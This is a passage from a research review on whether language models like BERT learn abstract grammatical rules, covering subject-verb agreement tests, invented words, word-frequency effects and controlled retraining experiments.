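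This result counts against the idea that BERT stores a table of subject-verb pairs. A new subject breaks up a familiar pair just as a new verb does, yet only the new verb hurt performance much. The pattern fits better with BERT having learned how particular verbs behave after particular stretches of nearby text. Lasri and colleagues conclude that BERT approximates the rule with various heuristics, some tied to word sequences that it could have memorised.

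A milder reading is that BERT has the agreement rule but applies it to the wrong noun. To choose the right verb in "The passion that identifies the sellers binds", a model has to notice that the relative clause ends at "sellers". In ordinary text, the meaning of the words just before the verb helps to mark that boundary, and random words hide it. The experiment can't distinguish the two readings, but on either one, BERT's success with attractors in ordinary text depends on how familiar the words are.

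That dependence may also explain why BERT handled distracting phrases in Wei and colleagues' nonce sentences. They randomized only the subject and the verb, so the words beside the verb still made sense together, whereas Lasri and colleagues replaced the nouns and verbs throughout.

### Which verbs the test includes

A test's result also depends on which verbs its author chose. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, pointed out that earlier tests used a small group of hand-picked verbs, and proposed two scores that cover many more. Write $c$ for the words around the blank, $v^{+}$ for the correct form of a verb (the target form) and $v^{-}$ for its other inflection (the competing form). The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the model prefers the target form:

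$$\mathrm{EW}(c) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \mathbf{1}\left[P(v^{+} \mid c) > P(v^{-} \mid c)\right]$$

The model-weighted score is the chance that the model would produce a correctly inflected verb, so the verbs it finds likely count for more:

$$\mathrm{MW}(c) = \frac{\sum_{v} P(v^{+} \mid c)}{\sum_{v} \left[P(v^{+} \mid c) + P(v^{-} \mid c)\right]}$$

Suppose that after "The dogs near the cat" a model gives probabilities of 0.30 to "are" and 0.02 to "is", 0.05 to "run" and 0.01 to "runs", and 0.0001 to "amuse" and 0.0003 to "amuses". It gives the correct plural form the higher probability for two of the three verbs, so its equally weighted score is 67%. Its model-weighted score is higher, at 92%, because it would almost never write the verb it gets wrong.

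Newman and colleagues found that language models produce correct verb forms with high probability but still struggle with agreement on unlikely verbs. According to Chang and Bergen's survey, the models were over 40% more accurate on verbs that the context already made probable. Chang and Bergen also credit Chaves and Richter (2021) with showing that accuracy depends on the particular nouns and verbs in a sentence.

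The equally weighted score is the relevant one for abstraction, since a rule over categories ought to cover "amuse" as well as "are". An idealised symbolic learner would score 100% on both measures. A learner with noisy observations would lose points on the equally weighted score, but only on verbs whose number it had trouble learning. A verb that is unlikely in one context may be common in others, so the noisy learner would have no reason to get its number wrong. If the drop in score tracks the verb's probability in context and not its overall frequency, it is harder to attribute to misclassified words.

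### Errors that people make too

People also fail to make verbs agree with their subjects. Bock and Miller studied these errors in 1991 and gave a well-known example, "The readiness of our conventional forces are at an all-time low". Nobody concludes from such an error that the person who made it lacks the agreement rule. The errors are regular enough that Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, use them to examine neural networks as models of human sentence processing.

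BERT is about as good as people at subject-verb agreement in meaningful sentences. Marvin and Linzen's human participants got 85% right when a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, 88% with a subject relative clause and 85% with an object relative clause. BERT scored 85%, 84% and 89% in Goldberg's test on nearly the same sentences.

Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, extended the comparison to nonce sentences. They used 30 meaningful and 30 nonce items for each of the same nine structures, and analysed the answers of 270 online participants who chose the better sentence in each pair. People were less accurate on nonce sentences in every structure except the simplest, and their accuracy tended to drop most in structures with an attractor. BERT's accuracy correlated positively with people's across structures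 ($R^2$ of 0.61 for meaningful sentences and 0.65 for nonce sentences), although each figure comes from only nine data points.

BERT's accuracy dropped further than people's when there was an attractor, and it varied much more from structure to structure. People also lost accuracy on complicated sentences without an attractor, such as those with the tested verb inside a relative clause, where the words next to the verb were enough for BERT. The study suggests that people depend on having read the whole sentence, while BERT depends more on local context.

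So attraction errors alone do not show that a model lacks the rule, because people who have the rule make them too. But this reasoning covers only a moderate rise in errors. BERT fell from good performance to near-guessing when Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau swapped in random words, while people's accuracy in the later experiment varied much less.

Another defence of BERT is that knowing grammar may not require every pattern to be fully abstract. Construction grammar, a family of linguistic theories, treats a language as a stock of constructions, some fully abstract and others tied to particular words. A learner could then have a general pattern for simple sentences and patterns more closely tied to particular words for complicated ones. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau accept that BERT's behaviour could be consistent with this view, and say that the model's brittleness should not lead us to reject its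 ability to learn grammar.

The defence works against the claim that grammar must be all or nothing, but it explains these results less persuasively, because it is compatible with almost any mixture of success and failure. To be tested on agreement, it would have to predict where the pattern is abstract and where it is tied to particular words. Adult speakers are very accurate on simple nonce sentences and still do reasonably well with attractors, so their agreement seems close to fully abstract. BERT's agreement across a relative clause is more closely tied to particular words than theirs, whichever theory of grammar is right.

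### Teaching a model a new word

Nonce sentences use real words, so a model can draw on whatever it learned about those words in training. When a word is invented, the experimenter controls almost everything the model knows about it. Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, adapted a method from research on infants to test whether BERT has categories such as noun and verb.

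BERT's vocabulary has a thousand spare entries that never occur in its training text. Each has an embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents a word. Kim and Smolensky used two of these entries as invented words and trained BERT on two sentences, one for each word. For example, they used "A blick needs two people", where "blick" must be a noun, and "She dax at the group", where "dax" must be a verb. They froze everything in the network except the two new embeddings, so any knowledge of how nouns and verbs behave had to be in BERT already.

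They then tested the words in new sentences. BERT should give "blick" a higher probability than "dax" in "I went to a ___", and the reverse in "I ___ with some friends". Each pair of categories had 400 test sentences, and they used half of them to decide when to stop training. BERT got between 67.3% and 88.1% of the rest right, depending on the pair.

This is well above guessing, but BERT needed an average of 51 passes over the two training sentences, at an unusually high learning rate, whereas an English speaker can class "blick" as a noun after hearing it once. Kim and Smolensky also warned that success does not prove abstraction, because BERT might treat "blick" like one particular noun whose embedding is close. They proposed testing whether a whole region of embeddings gives noun-like behaviour, as it should if BERT has a noun category, or only a single point.

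Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, carried out a version of this check. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and found that training moved each new word towards known words of its category. Then they picked points at random from the regions that known nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs occupy, converted the points back into full embeddings, and gave them to BERT as new words with no training at all. The table sets the accuracy of these words beside Kim and Smolensky's results, in per cent:

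| Categories to tell apart | Trained on two sentences | Sampled from the region, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1 | 81 |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1 | 80 |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3 | 89 |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3 | 70 |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7 | 87 |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2 | 93 |

The untrained words did better on every pair that includes adverbs. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not have used the same version of BERT, but it suggests that the first study's low adverb scores came from its training procedure. BERT may have had a usable adverb region that training on two sentences did not reliably find.

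The second column is also strong evidence against the single-neighbour explanation. A point defined by two coordinates keeps almost none of the detail that distinguishes one noun from another, so BERT's treatment of it must rest on something that nouns have in common. Misra and Kim argue that abstraction can arise from a compressed record of examples, so explanations based on abstraction and on stored examples need not conflict. They do not conclude that BERT has a rule in the traditional sense.

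These experiments test word classes, a coarser distinction than grammatical number. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023) applies the method to a subtler generalisation, the link between a noun's position in a sentence and its role in the event. The study teaches BERT and two related models a new word in one construction and tests it in others. It uses new words because a model with enough training data may have seen each real word in every kind of context, and would then behave as if it had learned the generalisation.

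### Invented adjectives

Hofmann and colleagues compared how well a rule model and an exemplar model predicted the nouns in "-ity" and "-ness" that GPT-J formed from invented adjectives. The version of the exemplar model that counted word tokens came out slightly ahead. In that version, a noun that occurs a thousand times in the training text has a thousand votes, whereas counting types gives each distinct noun one vote.

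The models form different nouns from the invented adjective "pepulative". Among real adjectives ending in "-lative", 88 have a noun in "-ity" and 27 have one in "-ness", so counting types favours "pepulativity". But one of the closest neighbours is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text against 26 for "manipulativity". The token-based exemplar model therefore chooses "pepulativeness", and so does GPT-J. The rule models choose "pepulativity" because their most reliable rule adds "-ity" to adjectives ending in "-tive".

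Hofmann and colleagues then asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. They also put the question to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The figures are the percentages of adjectives on which each model agreed with the majority of the speakers:

| Ending | Rule model, types | Exemplar model, types | Exemplar model, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
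| -able | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 | 96 |
| -ish | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| -ive | 72 | 76 | 70 | 63.2 | 44 |
| -ous | 56 | 64 | 52 | 50.3 | 40 |

The type-based exemplar model agreed most closely with people. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people generalise over the words they know, whereas GPT-J and GPT-4 generalise over how often they have met each word. The exemplar model's four-point lead over the rule model on "-ive" amounts to two of the 50 adjectives tested with that ending, so it is weak evidence that people use analogy. The difference between people and the language models is clearer. On the variable endings, GPT-4's agreement with people was no better than chance. However, the researchers tested GPT-4 differently, asking it directly which noun it preferred, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities.

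They also tested real adjectives to see whether GPT-J had stored the nouns formed from them. For 89.5% of 48,995 adjectives from the training text, GPT-J preferred whichever noun, the "-ity" or the "-ness" form, was more common in that text. Its extra confidence in frequent nouns was largest for adjective endings where similar adjectives are split between "-ity" and "-ness". A measure of this split accounted for 75% of the variation in the frequency effect.

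An analogical model predicts this pattern, because a word's frequency matters more when its neighbours don't clearly favour one ending. But a learner that combined a general tendency for each ending with a memory for common words would also show this pattern, because its memory would add least where the tendency was already strong.

The finding matters for agreement because a model that learns from tokens will have seen a few very common subjects and verbs many thousands of times, and these could dominate how it handles new ones. Tests that use only familiar verbs will not reveal this effect, nor will averages over verbs weighted by the model's own probabilities.

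### Languages that exist only in the prompt

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, invented whole languages and described them to several models in plain English, with no example sentences. The phrase "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, has become a label for the view that language models only recombine surface patterns of words. Zimmerman and colleagues chose rules whose correct output looks very unlike ordinary text, so that a model relying on familiar word sequences would tend to get them wrong.

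The researchers ran GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, one of which reasons step by step before answering, and collected 50 outputs for each rule. One task listed rare letter pairs and told the model either to write a story in a new language built from them or to ignore them and write in English. If models merely echoed the prompt, both instructions should have given similar results. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare letter pairs was 57% when it was told to use them and 0.2% when it was told to ignore them. Llama, the only model without further training to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference.

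The translation tasks were harder. One required a model to convert sentences between two systems in which the same endings marked different tenses. For example, "-qw" meant past in the first and future in the second, so copying the endings across would give the wrong meaning. In another, the language was written mostly in digits and punctuation, and the prompt and the correct answer had no characters in common. On that task, the reasoning version of Qwen had a median similarity to the answer key of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, and sometimes matched it exactly. GPT-4o was next at 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

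Such success would mean little if the answers were in the training data. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, a phrase about zero as a word boundary. It appeared between one and four times in some of the collections, in unrelated contexts. They also used a model built from word-sequence counts in the same collections to predict how the answers to the translation prompts should continue. It predicted a token from the correct answer for one of 12 prompt variants, and for none once they took token order into account.

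Memorised answers are therefore an unlikely explanation, and the item-specific learner could not produce an exact translation into a language it has never seen. The study acknowledges that it does not show how the models represent the rules. It also differs from an agreement test because the prompt states the rule and the model only has to apply it. A model could be good at following stated rules and still handle English agreement with a collection of narrow patterns.

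The searches are least informative about Qwen, which did best and passed the digit language, because its training text is private and the eight collections are only a substitute for it. OLMo is the only one of the four models whose developers publish its training text, and it failed the digit language. A search for exact strings would also miss a similar puzzle in different words, such as an exercise from a linguistics competition. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the low scores on the digit language are weak evidence about what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

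## Training experiments that change how often a verb form is seen

In Wei and colleagues' nonce sentences, BERT's agreement errors depended heavily on how common the target verb form was in the training text compared with the competing form. When the target form was at least 16 times as common, BERT chose wrongly in 2.2% of sentences. When the competing form was at least 16 times as common, it chose wrongly in 62.5%, which is worse than guessing.

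"Combat" appears 102 times as often as "combats" in that text. After a plural subject, where "combat" is correct, BERT almost never misses it. After a singular subject, BERT usually picks "combat" anyway. Other verbs with lopsided counts follow the same pattern (error rates in per cent):

| Verb | How many times as common the plural form is | Error when the plural is correct | Error when the singular is correct | Average |
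|---|---|---|---|---|
| long, longs | 490 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 49.3 |
| combat, combats | 102 | 0.2 | 79.6 | 39.9 |
| fish, fishes | 18 | 0.6 | 88.0 | 44.3 |
| speed, speeds | 9 | 0.2 | 74.1 | 37.2 |
| Verb-frequency baseline | any | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The nonce set tests both forms of a verb equally often, so the last column gives BERT's overall error on each verb. On "long", BERT did no better than a heuristic that ignores the subject. The four verbs in the table are among the worst of the 336. The average error for verbs with a ratio of 16 or more is about 32%, so the subject usually still has some influence.

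The ratio can't be the whole explanation, because BERT did worse on "fishes" than on "combats", which is much more heavily outnumbered. These verbs are also unusual, since "long" is nearly always an adjective and "combat" is usually a noun. The counts include those uses too.

### Two kinds of frequency

BERT can have difficulty with a verb form because the form is rare, which gives the model little chance to learn whether it is singular or plural. It can also have difficulty because the competing form is more common, however often the correct form appears. A 2015 review by Ambridge and others describes both effects in children, with common forms preventing errors when they are correct and causing errors when another form is needed. Wei and colleagues took their two hypotheses from that review.

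"Combats" is both rare and outnumbered, so its high error rate fits either explanation. This is true of many verb forms, because the count of the target form $v^{+}$ enters both measures. If $f$ is a form's count in the training text and $v^{-}$ is the competing form, then

$$\log \frac{f(v^{+})}{f(v^{-})} = \log f(v^{+}) - \log f(v^{-})$$

Raising the count of the target form raises both its absolute frequency and its relative frequency. Across Wei and colleagues' 672 verb forms, one measure accounts for only 36% of the variation in the other, so a regression could try to separate their effects. Unlike a regression, changing the training text can correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how often a form serves as a noun.

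### Sixty verbs removed and put back

Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, such as "publish", "marry" and "emphasize", whose singular and plural forms each occurred at least 10,000 times in Wikipedia. They deleted every sentence that contained one of these verbs, put back a set number, and trained a new BERT from scratch, then repeated the process with a different number. Few of the 60 verbs are also common nouns, which removes most of the problem with "combat". The size of the training text changed by less than 1%, and the models that saw the verbs least and most often filled in blanks almost equally well overall (59.91% and 59.96%).

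The first set of models tested absolute frequency. Each saw the same number of sentences for the singular form as for the plural form, so the verb-frequency baseline could do no better than a coin toss. The table gives the error on nonce sentences, combining seen and unseen subject-verb pairs in proportion to their numbers:

| Training sentences per verb form | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 |
| 3 | 48.9 |
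| 10 | 45.1 |
| 30 | 30.8 |
| 100 | 23.6 |
| 300 | 22.7 |
| 1,000 | 20.1 |
| 3,000 | 16.7 |
| 10,000 | 14.9 |

BERT performed at or near chance until it had been trained on about ten sentences per verb form. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 sentences, and a further hundredfold increase reduced the error by only nine points. Wei and colleagues conclude that BERT needs between 10 and 100 examples to learn whether a verb form is singular or plural, although a single sentence can be enough to show this.

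The table also shows that BERT still got about one nonce sentence in seven wrong after training on 10,000 examples of each verb form. Neither form was rare or outnumbered, so something else must cause these errors, perhaps trouble finding the subject.

The figure of 10 to 100 probably depends on how text is split into units for the model. Wei and colleagues put each verb form into BERT's vocabulary as a single unit, so BERT's input did not show that "publishes" is "publish" plus an ending that other singular verbs share. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, a test of how models handle rare words, trained the same kind of network on whole words, on pieces of words and on single letters. With 10 million words of training text, the whole-word model scored 72.0% and the letter model 81.8%. The score combines one task about word meaning with two about grammar, and the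 letter model's advantage was in grammar. Its grammar accuracy fell only slightly on rare words, presumably because it could treat the "-s" separately from the rest of the word.

To test the effect of relative frequency, Wei and colleagues split the 60 verbs at random into two groups of 30. In one group they fixed the count of the plural form and varied the count of the singular. In the other they did the reverse, so that any general preference for singular or plural forms would cancel out. If "propose" were in the first group, BERT's training data might always contain it 100 times, while "proposes" appeared anywhere from once to 10,000 times. The ratio between the forms would then range from 100:1 to 1:100. They also ran the experiment with a fixed count of 1,000.

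As one verb form became more common in training, BERT's error on that form fell. Its error on the competing form rose, although BERT had seen the competing form exactly as often as before. The rise is easier to interpret because only the competing form's relative frequency had changed. The form that became more common gained in both absolute and relative frequency, so either or both could explain its lower error.

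Other models besides BERT have this bias. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) compared the third of minimal pairs in which word frequency most favoured the correct sentence with the third in which it most favoured the incorrect one. Accuracy differed by up to 13.7 percentage points in standard models of the time. The study did not change the training data, and its pairs covered many constructions besides agreement.

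### What the frequency effects rule out

Either curve alone rules out the idealised symbolic learner as a description of BERT, but neither alone shows that BERT is an item-specific learner.

The symbolic learner with noisy observations would also show the absolute effect, because it has to learn each verb's number before it can apply the rule. The retrained models did about as well on unseen subject-verb pairs as on seen ones, so BERT had to learn something about each verb form but not about each pair.

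The effect of relative frequency is harder for the noisy-learner account to explain. If BERT saw "propose" 100 times in every run, it should have been equally sure of the verb's number each time, and the error should have stayed flat. The rising error looks more like the verb-frequency baseline. Still, learning to predict text favors common words whether or not the model has a rule, and only its internal states can show whether it has a rule that the more frequent form overrides. Children's errors call for similar caution, because children make more errors when the competing form is common but still grow up to know the rule.

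This method also counts every use of a verb form equally. For example, "to publish" adds to the count of "publish" but gives no evidence that "publish" is plural. Wei and colleagues describe no step that separates infinitive from plural uses, so their 100 sentences for a plural form may contain fewer than 100 useful examples. Two forms with the same count may therefore provide different amounts of evidence.

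More recent retraining work controls for this kind of difference. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) studies how a learner comes to avoid sentences like "Tom laughed me". Wang and colleagues trained small models on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, they made one version of the text without sentences like "she made me laugh", and another without an equal number of other sentences containing the verb. The verb was equally frequent in both versions, so only the mix of its uses differed. The models assigned lower probability to sentences like "Tom laughed me" when the "made me laugh" sentences were missing. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite if those sentences served as evidence against "laughed me". This matters for the agreement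 experiments because a model can learn different things from two verbs that are equally frequent.

### Noun frequency

Nouns give a very different result. Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, tested BERT, GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, another next-word model, on between 704 and 916 nouns for people and animals. They put each noun into ten kinds of sentence. Six tested subject-verb agreement, some with distracting nouns, and four tested reflexive pronouns ("the lawyer incriminated himself"). For each noun and each kind of sentence, they filled in the other words at random 500 times and averaged a score. For the simplest agreement sentences, the score is

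$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{the horse walks})}{P(\text{the horse walk})} + \log\frac{P(\text{the horses walk})}{P(\text{the horses walks})}\right]$$

They then compared the scores with how often the nouns appeared in text similar or identical to what the models had trained on. Noun frequency varied by more than four orders of magnitude but explained at most 0.1% of the variation in scores. Nouns that occurred about a hundred times did no worse than nouns that occurred a million times. Wei and colleagues also found no effect of noun frequency in their own nonce sentences.

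The formula shows why this study could not have detected the verb effect. If a model gives "walk" a higher probability simply because it is common, the first term goes down and the second goes up by the same amount, so the bias cancels. The study also paired each noun with a random sample of verbs. Yu and colleagues say that their study covers only nouns and leave verbs to future work.

They then taught BERT and GPT-2 two invented nouns, a singular "wug" and a plural "wuz", with just five sentences of further training. After training on sentences like "The wug is tall", the models did about as well on the new nouns as on real ones. Training on reflexive sentences ("The wug hurt himself") worked about as well, but training on sentences like "The wug walks" worked less well. The models had more trouble with the new nouns when a relative clause came between the subject and the verb.

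Sentences that showed a noun's number only through their meaning helped much less with agreement. Yu and colleagues wrote some in the past tense, where English verbs other than "be" have the same form in the singular and plural. For example, a reader can infer from "The wuz constituted a majority of the team" that there is more than one wuz. Such sentences improved the models' use of "themselves", but the models did about as well on subject-verb agreement as before the extra training. So five sentences can be enough, provided they mark the number grammatically.

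Yu and colleagues present their results as a paradox. Some nouns scored better than others, and a noun that scored well on one task or in one model tended to score well in others. Yet if five sentences are enough to teach a model a noun's number, models should learn every noun with thousands of examples almost perfectly. The researchers considered whether the models had learned the nouns and then forgotten them, but forgetting should have affected rare nouns most, and it didn't.

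Part of the paradox may come from the measure. The score is the size of the model's preference, so a noun can score below average even if the model gets every pair right. Some nouns may make the verb that follows easier to predict.

### Why verbs and nouns may differ

The two studies can both be right if the position of the word matters. In an agreement test, the verb is the word that the model has to predict, and the subject noun is part of the context. Let $c$ be the rest of the sentence, including the subject. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the target form are

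$$\frac{P(v^{+} \mid c)}{P(v^{-} \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid v^{+})}{P(c \mid v^{-})} \times \frac{P(v^{+})}{P(v^{-})}$$

The last factor is the ratio of the two verb frequencies, about 1 to 102 when "combats" is correct. The noun's frequency affects the probability of the context, $P(c)$, but this is the same for both verb forms and cancels out. A good predictor of text should therefore be sensitive to how common the verb forms are. There is no reason to expect it to do better on common nouns, once it has seen each noun often enough to learn whether it is singular or plural.

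Neither study tested this interpretation. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that Yu and colleagues' nouns were not very rare. They occurred about a hundred times or more, and BERT's errors on the retrained verbs were already levelling off at that frequency. But the error rate on the verbs fell by another nine points between 100 and 10,000 examples, while the noun scores showed no trend over an even wider range.

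Differences in training also help reconcile the figures of five sentences for a noun and 10 to 100 for a verb form. Yu and colleagues gave their five sentences, one after another, to a network that had finished its main training. Wei and colleagues' sentences were scattered through 2.3 billion tokens, and the network was still learning everything else.

One direct test would repeat the 60-verb experiment with nouns, removing them and putting them back at set counts. Another would make the noun the word to be predicted, as in "The [section/sections] adds nothing". If the interpretation is right, the more common noun form should then cause errors the same way "combat" does.

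Algayres and colleagues offer some indirect support. Their agreement items change the noun, as in "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyzes", so the probability of the noun form affects the score. They normally compare two correct sentences with two incorrect ones containing the same words, which cancels any preference for the more common noun. With this method, agreement scores were higher for common nouns than for rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for models trained on 10 million words (1 would mean a perfect ordering). When they scored the sentences in ordinary pairs, the correlation was −0.18. Raw word frequency evidently interfered with the pairwise scores, as one would expect if the frequency of the predicted word matters.

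The same study shows that noun frequency can matter when the nouns are rare enough. Agreement accuracy was lower for the rarest nouns, including forms that never occurred in training, than for the most common ones. The drop was 12.6 points in models trained on 10 million words and 7.9 points in models trained on 100 million. These figures also cover agreement with reflexive pronouns and with words like "this". Accuracy on the word-meaning task fell by about 30 points for both training sizes.

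### Rare words in larger models

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about rare words. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt BLiMP, a standard collection of English minimal pairs, with common, rare and very rare words. Across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy on subject-verb agreement was 83.4% with common words, 87.2% with rare words and 85.8% with very rare ones. The models were less accurate with rarer words when a pair required knowledge of a particular word. For example, "Splicers weren't flounced" is wrong because "flounce" doesn't take an object. On one set of passive sentences like this, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 65.8%.

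White and Arase suggest that agreement improved because common words can mislead a model. "Sergeants have" is a familiar sequence, so a model may wrongly choose "have" in "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants [has/have]". Smaller frequency differences between verb forms may have helped too. Their common words could differ in frequency by up to a factor of 100, but their very rare words by only up to a factor of 10. If they applied these limits to both forms of a verb, competing forms had less of an advantage in the very rare set.

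A large model may also have seen these "very rare" words many times. A typical word in that set occurs about once in 14 million words, or roughly 70,000 times in a trillion, and the largest models train on trillions of words. That is far more than the 100 examples at which BERT's learning curve began to flatten. White and Arase used outside estimates of word frequency, so the true counts are unknown, but their result probably provides little evidence about words that a model has seen only ten times.

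Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, found a large effect of word frequency in older and smaller models. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, got 96% of agreement pairs right when the words were common and 71% when they were rare, while a small GPT-2 trained on 50 million words got 91% and 60%. Liu and Kim sorted sentences from existing test collections by word frequency, so the common and rare items may also differ in difficulty. White and Arase instead built the same constructions at every frequency level.

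Liu and Kim then gave the models access to stored training examples. Before predicting each word, the model looked up 16 similar contexts and gave the words that had followed them a quarter of the weight in its prediction. Accuracy on rare-word agreement rose from 71% to 83% in GPT-2 XL and from 60% to 76% in the small model, with no gain on common words. Examples with the same sentence structure helped most, while those chosen only for similar meaning helped little. A memory for examples can therefore support agreement on rare words, as an exemplar account would predict, but a gap of 12 to 14 points between common and rare words remained. Testing whether that gap comes from low counts or from harder sentences would require matched sentences like White and Arase's, sorted by how often each word occurs in the model's own training text.

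## Training experiments that withhold particular combinations

Wei and colleagues controlled how often BERT saw each of 60 verbs but not which nouns appeared with them, so their unseen pairs may have differed from the seen pairs in other ways too. Experimenters who choose the missing pairs in advance can make the words in both groups equally common. They can also train many models that differ only in their pairings and measure the effect of those pairings.

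### An artificial language with missing pairs

Hobbs and McCoy did this in *Collocational bootstrapping*, using a small artificial language with 40 noun stems and 40 verb stems, each with a singular and a plural form, plus "the", "by" and "near". The network receives every word as a single unit, so it cannot use spelling. Each sentence has a subject and a verb, and may have a prepositional phrase before the subject, after it, or both, as in "by the swimmer the singer by the dancer sings".

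For each verb, Hobbs and McCoy withheld ten of the 40 nouns from every sentence containing that verb, even from prepositional phrases. The withheld set shifts along the list of nouns from one verb to the next, so every noun is missing for some verbs and is a common subject of others. Word rarity therefore can't explain a failure on the withheld pairs.

They drew each verb's subject from the other 30 nouns, ranked in an order specific to that verb. As in Zipf's law, the probability of a noun falls with its rank $r$:

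$$P(r) = \frac{r^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{k=1}^{30} k^{-\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how varied a verb's subjects are. The formula gives these shares of a verb's sentences, though the rule that no sentence may occur twice will have changed them somewhat:

| $\alpha$ | Commonest subject | Second | Thirtieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 1.4 | 41% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 83% | 10% | 0.003% |

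Hobbs and McCoy tried every value from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, plus an extreme setting in which each verb has only one subject. At each setting they trained ten two-layer transformers from scratch, 320 in all. Each was a small version of GPT-2 with about 1.6 million parameters. For each run they generated 12,000 sentences and used 80% of them for training.

In every training sentence, the nouns are either all singular or all plural. "The singer by the dancer sings" therefore fits both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that a verb agrees with the nearest noun before it. The training data contains no sentences like "the singer by the dancers sings", which would distinguish the two rules. The only clue is which nouns go with which verbs. If "singer" is often the subject of "sings", while the nouns in prepositional phrases vary at random, a learner can work out that the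 verb belongs with the noun in subject position. After many such cases, it could apply the same pattern to any noun and verb.

The clue is strongest when each verb has only one subject, but then a learner can memorize the pairs. When every noun is an equally likely subject, memorizing pairs doesn't help, but the clue also disappears. It was therefore not obvious in advance that any value of $\alpha$ would work.

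### Four tests

Each test has 1,000 minimal pairs of the longest sentence type, with one noun before the subject and another between the subject and the verb. In two of the tests, both extra nouns are attractors, so a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun or the first noun gets every item wrong.

| Subject-verb pair | Other nouns | Example | Low $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ near 1.4 | High $\alpha$ |
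|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Match the subject | Near the fisher the bridger near the miner [listens/listen] | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Unseen | Match the subject | Near the crafter the twirler near the singer [lassos/lasso] | High | High, starting to fall | Falls |
| Seen | Attractors | By the protectors the trader by the teachers [trades/trade] | Poor | High | Approaches 100% |
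| Unseen | Attractors | By the climbers the driver by the writers [hunts/hunt] | Poor | Near-perfect | Poor |

With very varied subjects, the networks chose the right verb form for unseen noun-verb pairs as long as all the nouns in the sentence had the same number. They had sorted the nouns into singular and plural but had not learned which noun the verb agrees with. So a network can succeed on unseen pairs without having learned the agreement rule. A test of the rule also needs attractors, which are other nouns that differ in number from the subject.

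When subjects were very predictable, the networks handled attractors almost perfectly on familiar pairs, so someone who tested only those pairs would conclude that the networks had learned the rule. Their failure on unseen pairs suggests that they relied on particular combinations, as an item-specific learner would. They had evidence about which nouns were singular, because the nouns in the prepositional phrases always matched the subject's number and varied freely even at the extreme setting.

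At about 1.4, the networks did well on all four tests. The architecture, vocabulary and number of sentences were the same throughout, so only the variety of the pairings determined whether a network behaved as if it had memorised them or learned a rule. The question of whether transformers memorise or generalise can therefore only be answered for a particular training text. The result also suggests why one model may apply a rule to some verbs and rely on memorised pairings for others, because in real text some verbs have far more predictable subjects than others.

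Hobbs and McCoy then measured how varied the pairings are in speech to children. They fitted the same kind of curve to 2.8 million subject-verb pairs from adults talking to children up to the age of eight. For the 100 most frequent verbs, the best fit was $\alpha = 1.43$. It ranged from 1.46 in speech to babies under one to 1.23 in speech to six-year-olds.

The researchers draw no strong conclusion from the striking match with 1.4, because their artificial sentences differ too much from real speech and a simulation can only show that a strategy would work, not that children use it. They also point out that children, and networks trained on speech to children, still make errors with attractors. There are two more reasons for caution. The parser's label for subjects covers pronouns such as "you" and "it", and the paper mentions no step that removes them, so the estimate may mostly reflect pronouns.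 The best value for a language with 30 possible subjects per verb also need not be the best for a language with thousands.

### Removing a whole construction

Experimenters can also withhold a whole construction. In filtered corpus training, described in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), they remove every sentence that contains the construction, train a new model on the rest, and test it on the construction. The model can then succeed only through indirect evidence. Oba and colleagues use this term in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) for information from which a learner has to infer what is grammatical, as opposed to direct examples.

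Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether models can learn phrases like "a beautiful five days" without seeing any in training. These phrases are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They found 2,448 of them in a training text of 100 million words, about one in every 5,000 utterances, and trained models on the text with and without them. A model passed a test item if it scored the phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days", after an adjustment for word frequency. Models trained on the full text passed about 70% of items, and models that had never seen the construction passed 47%.

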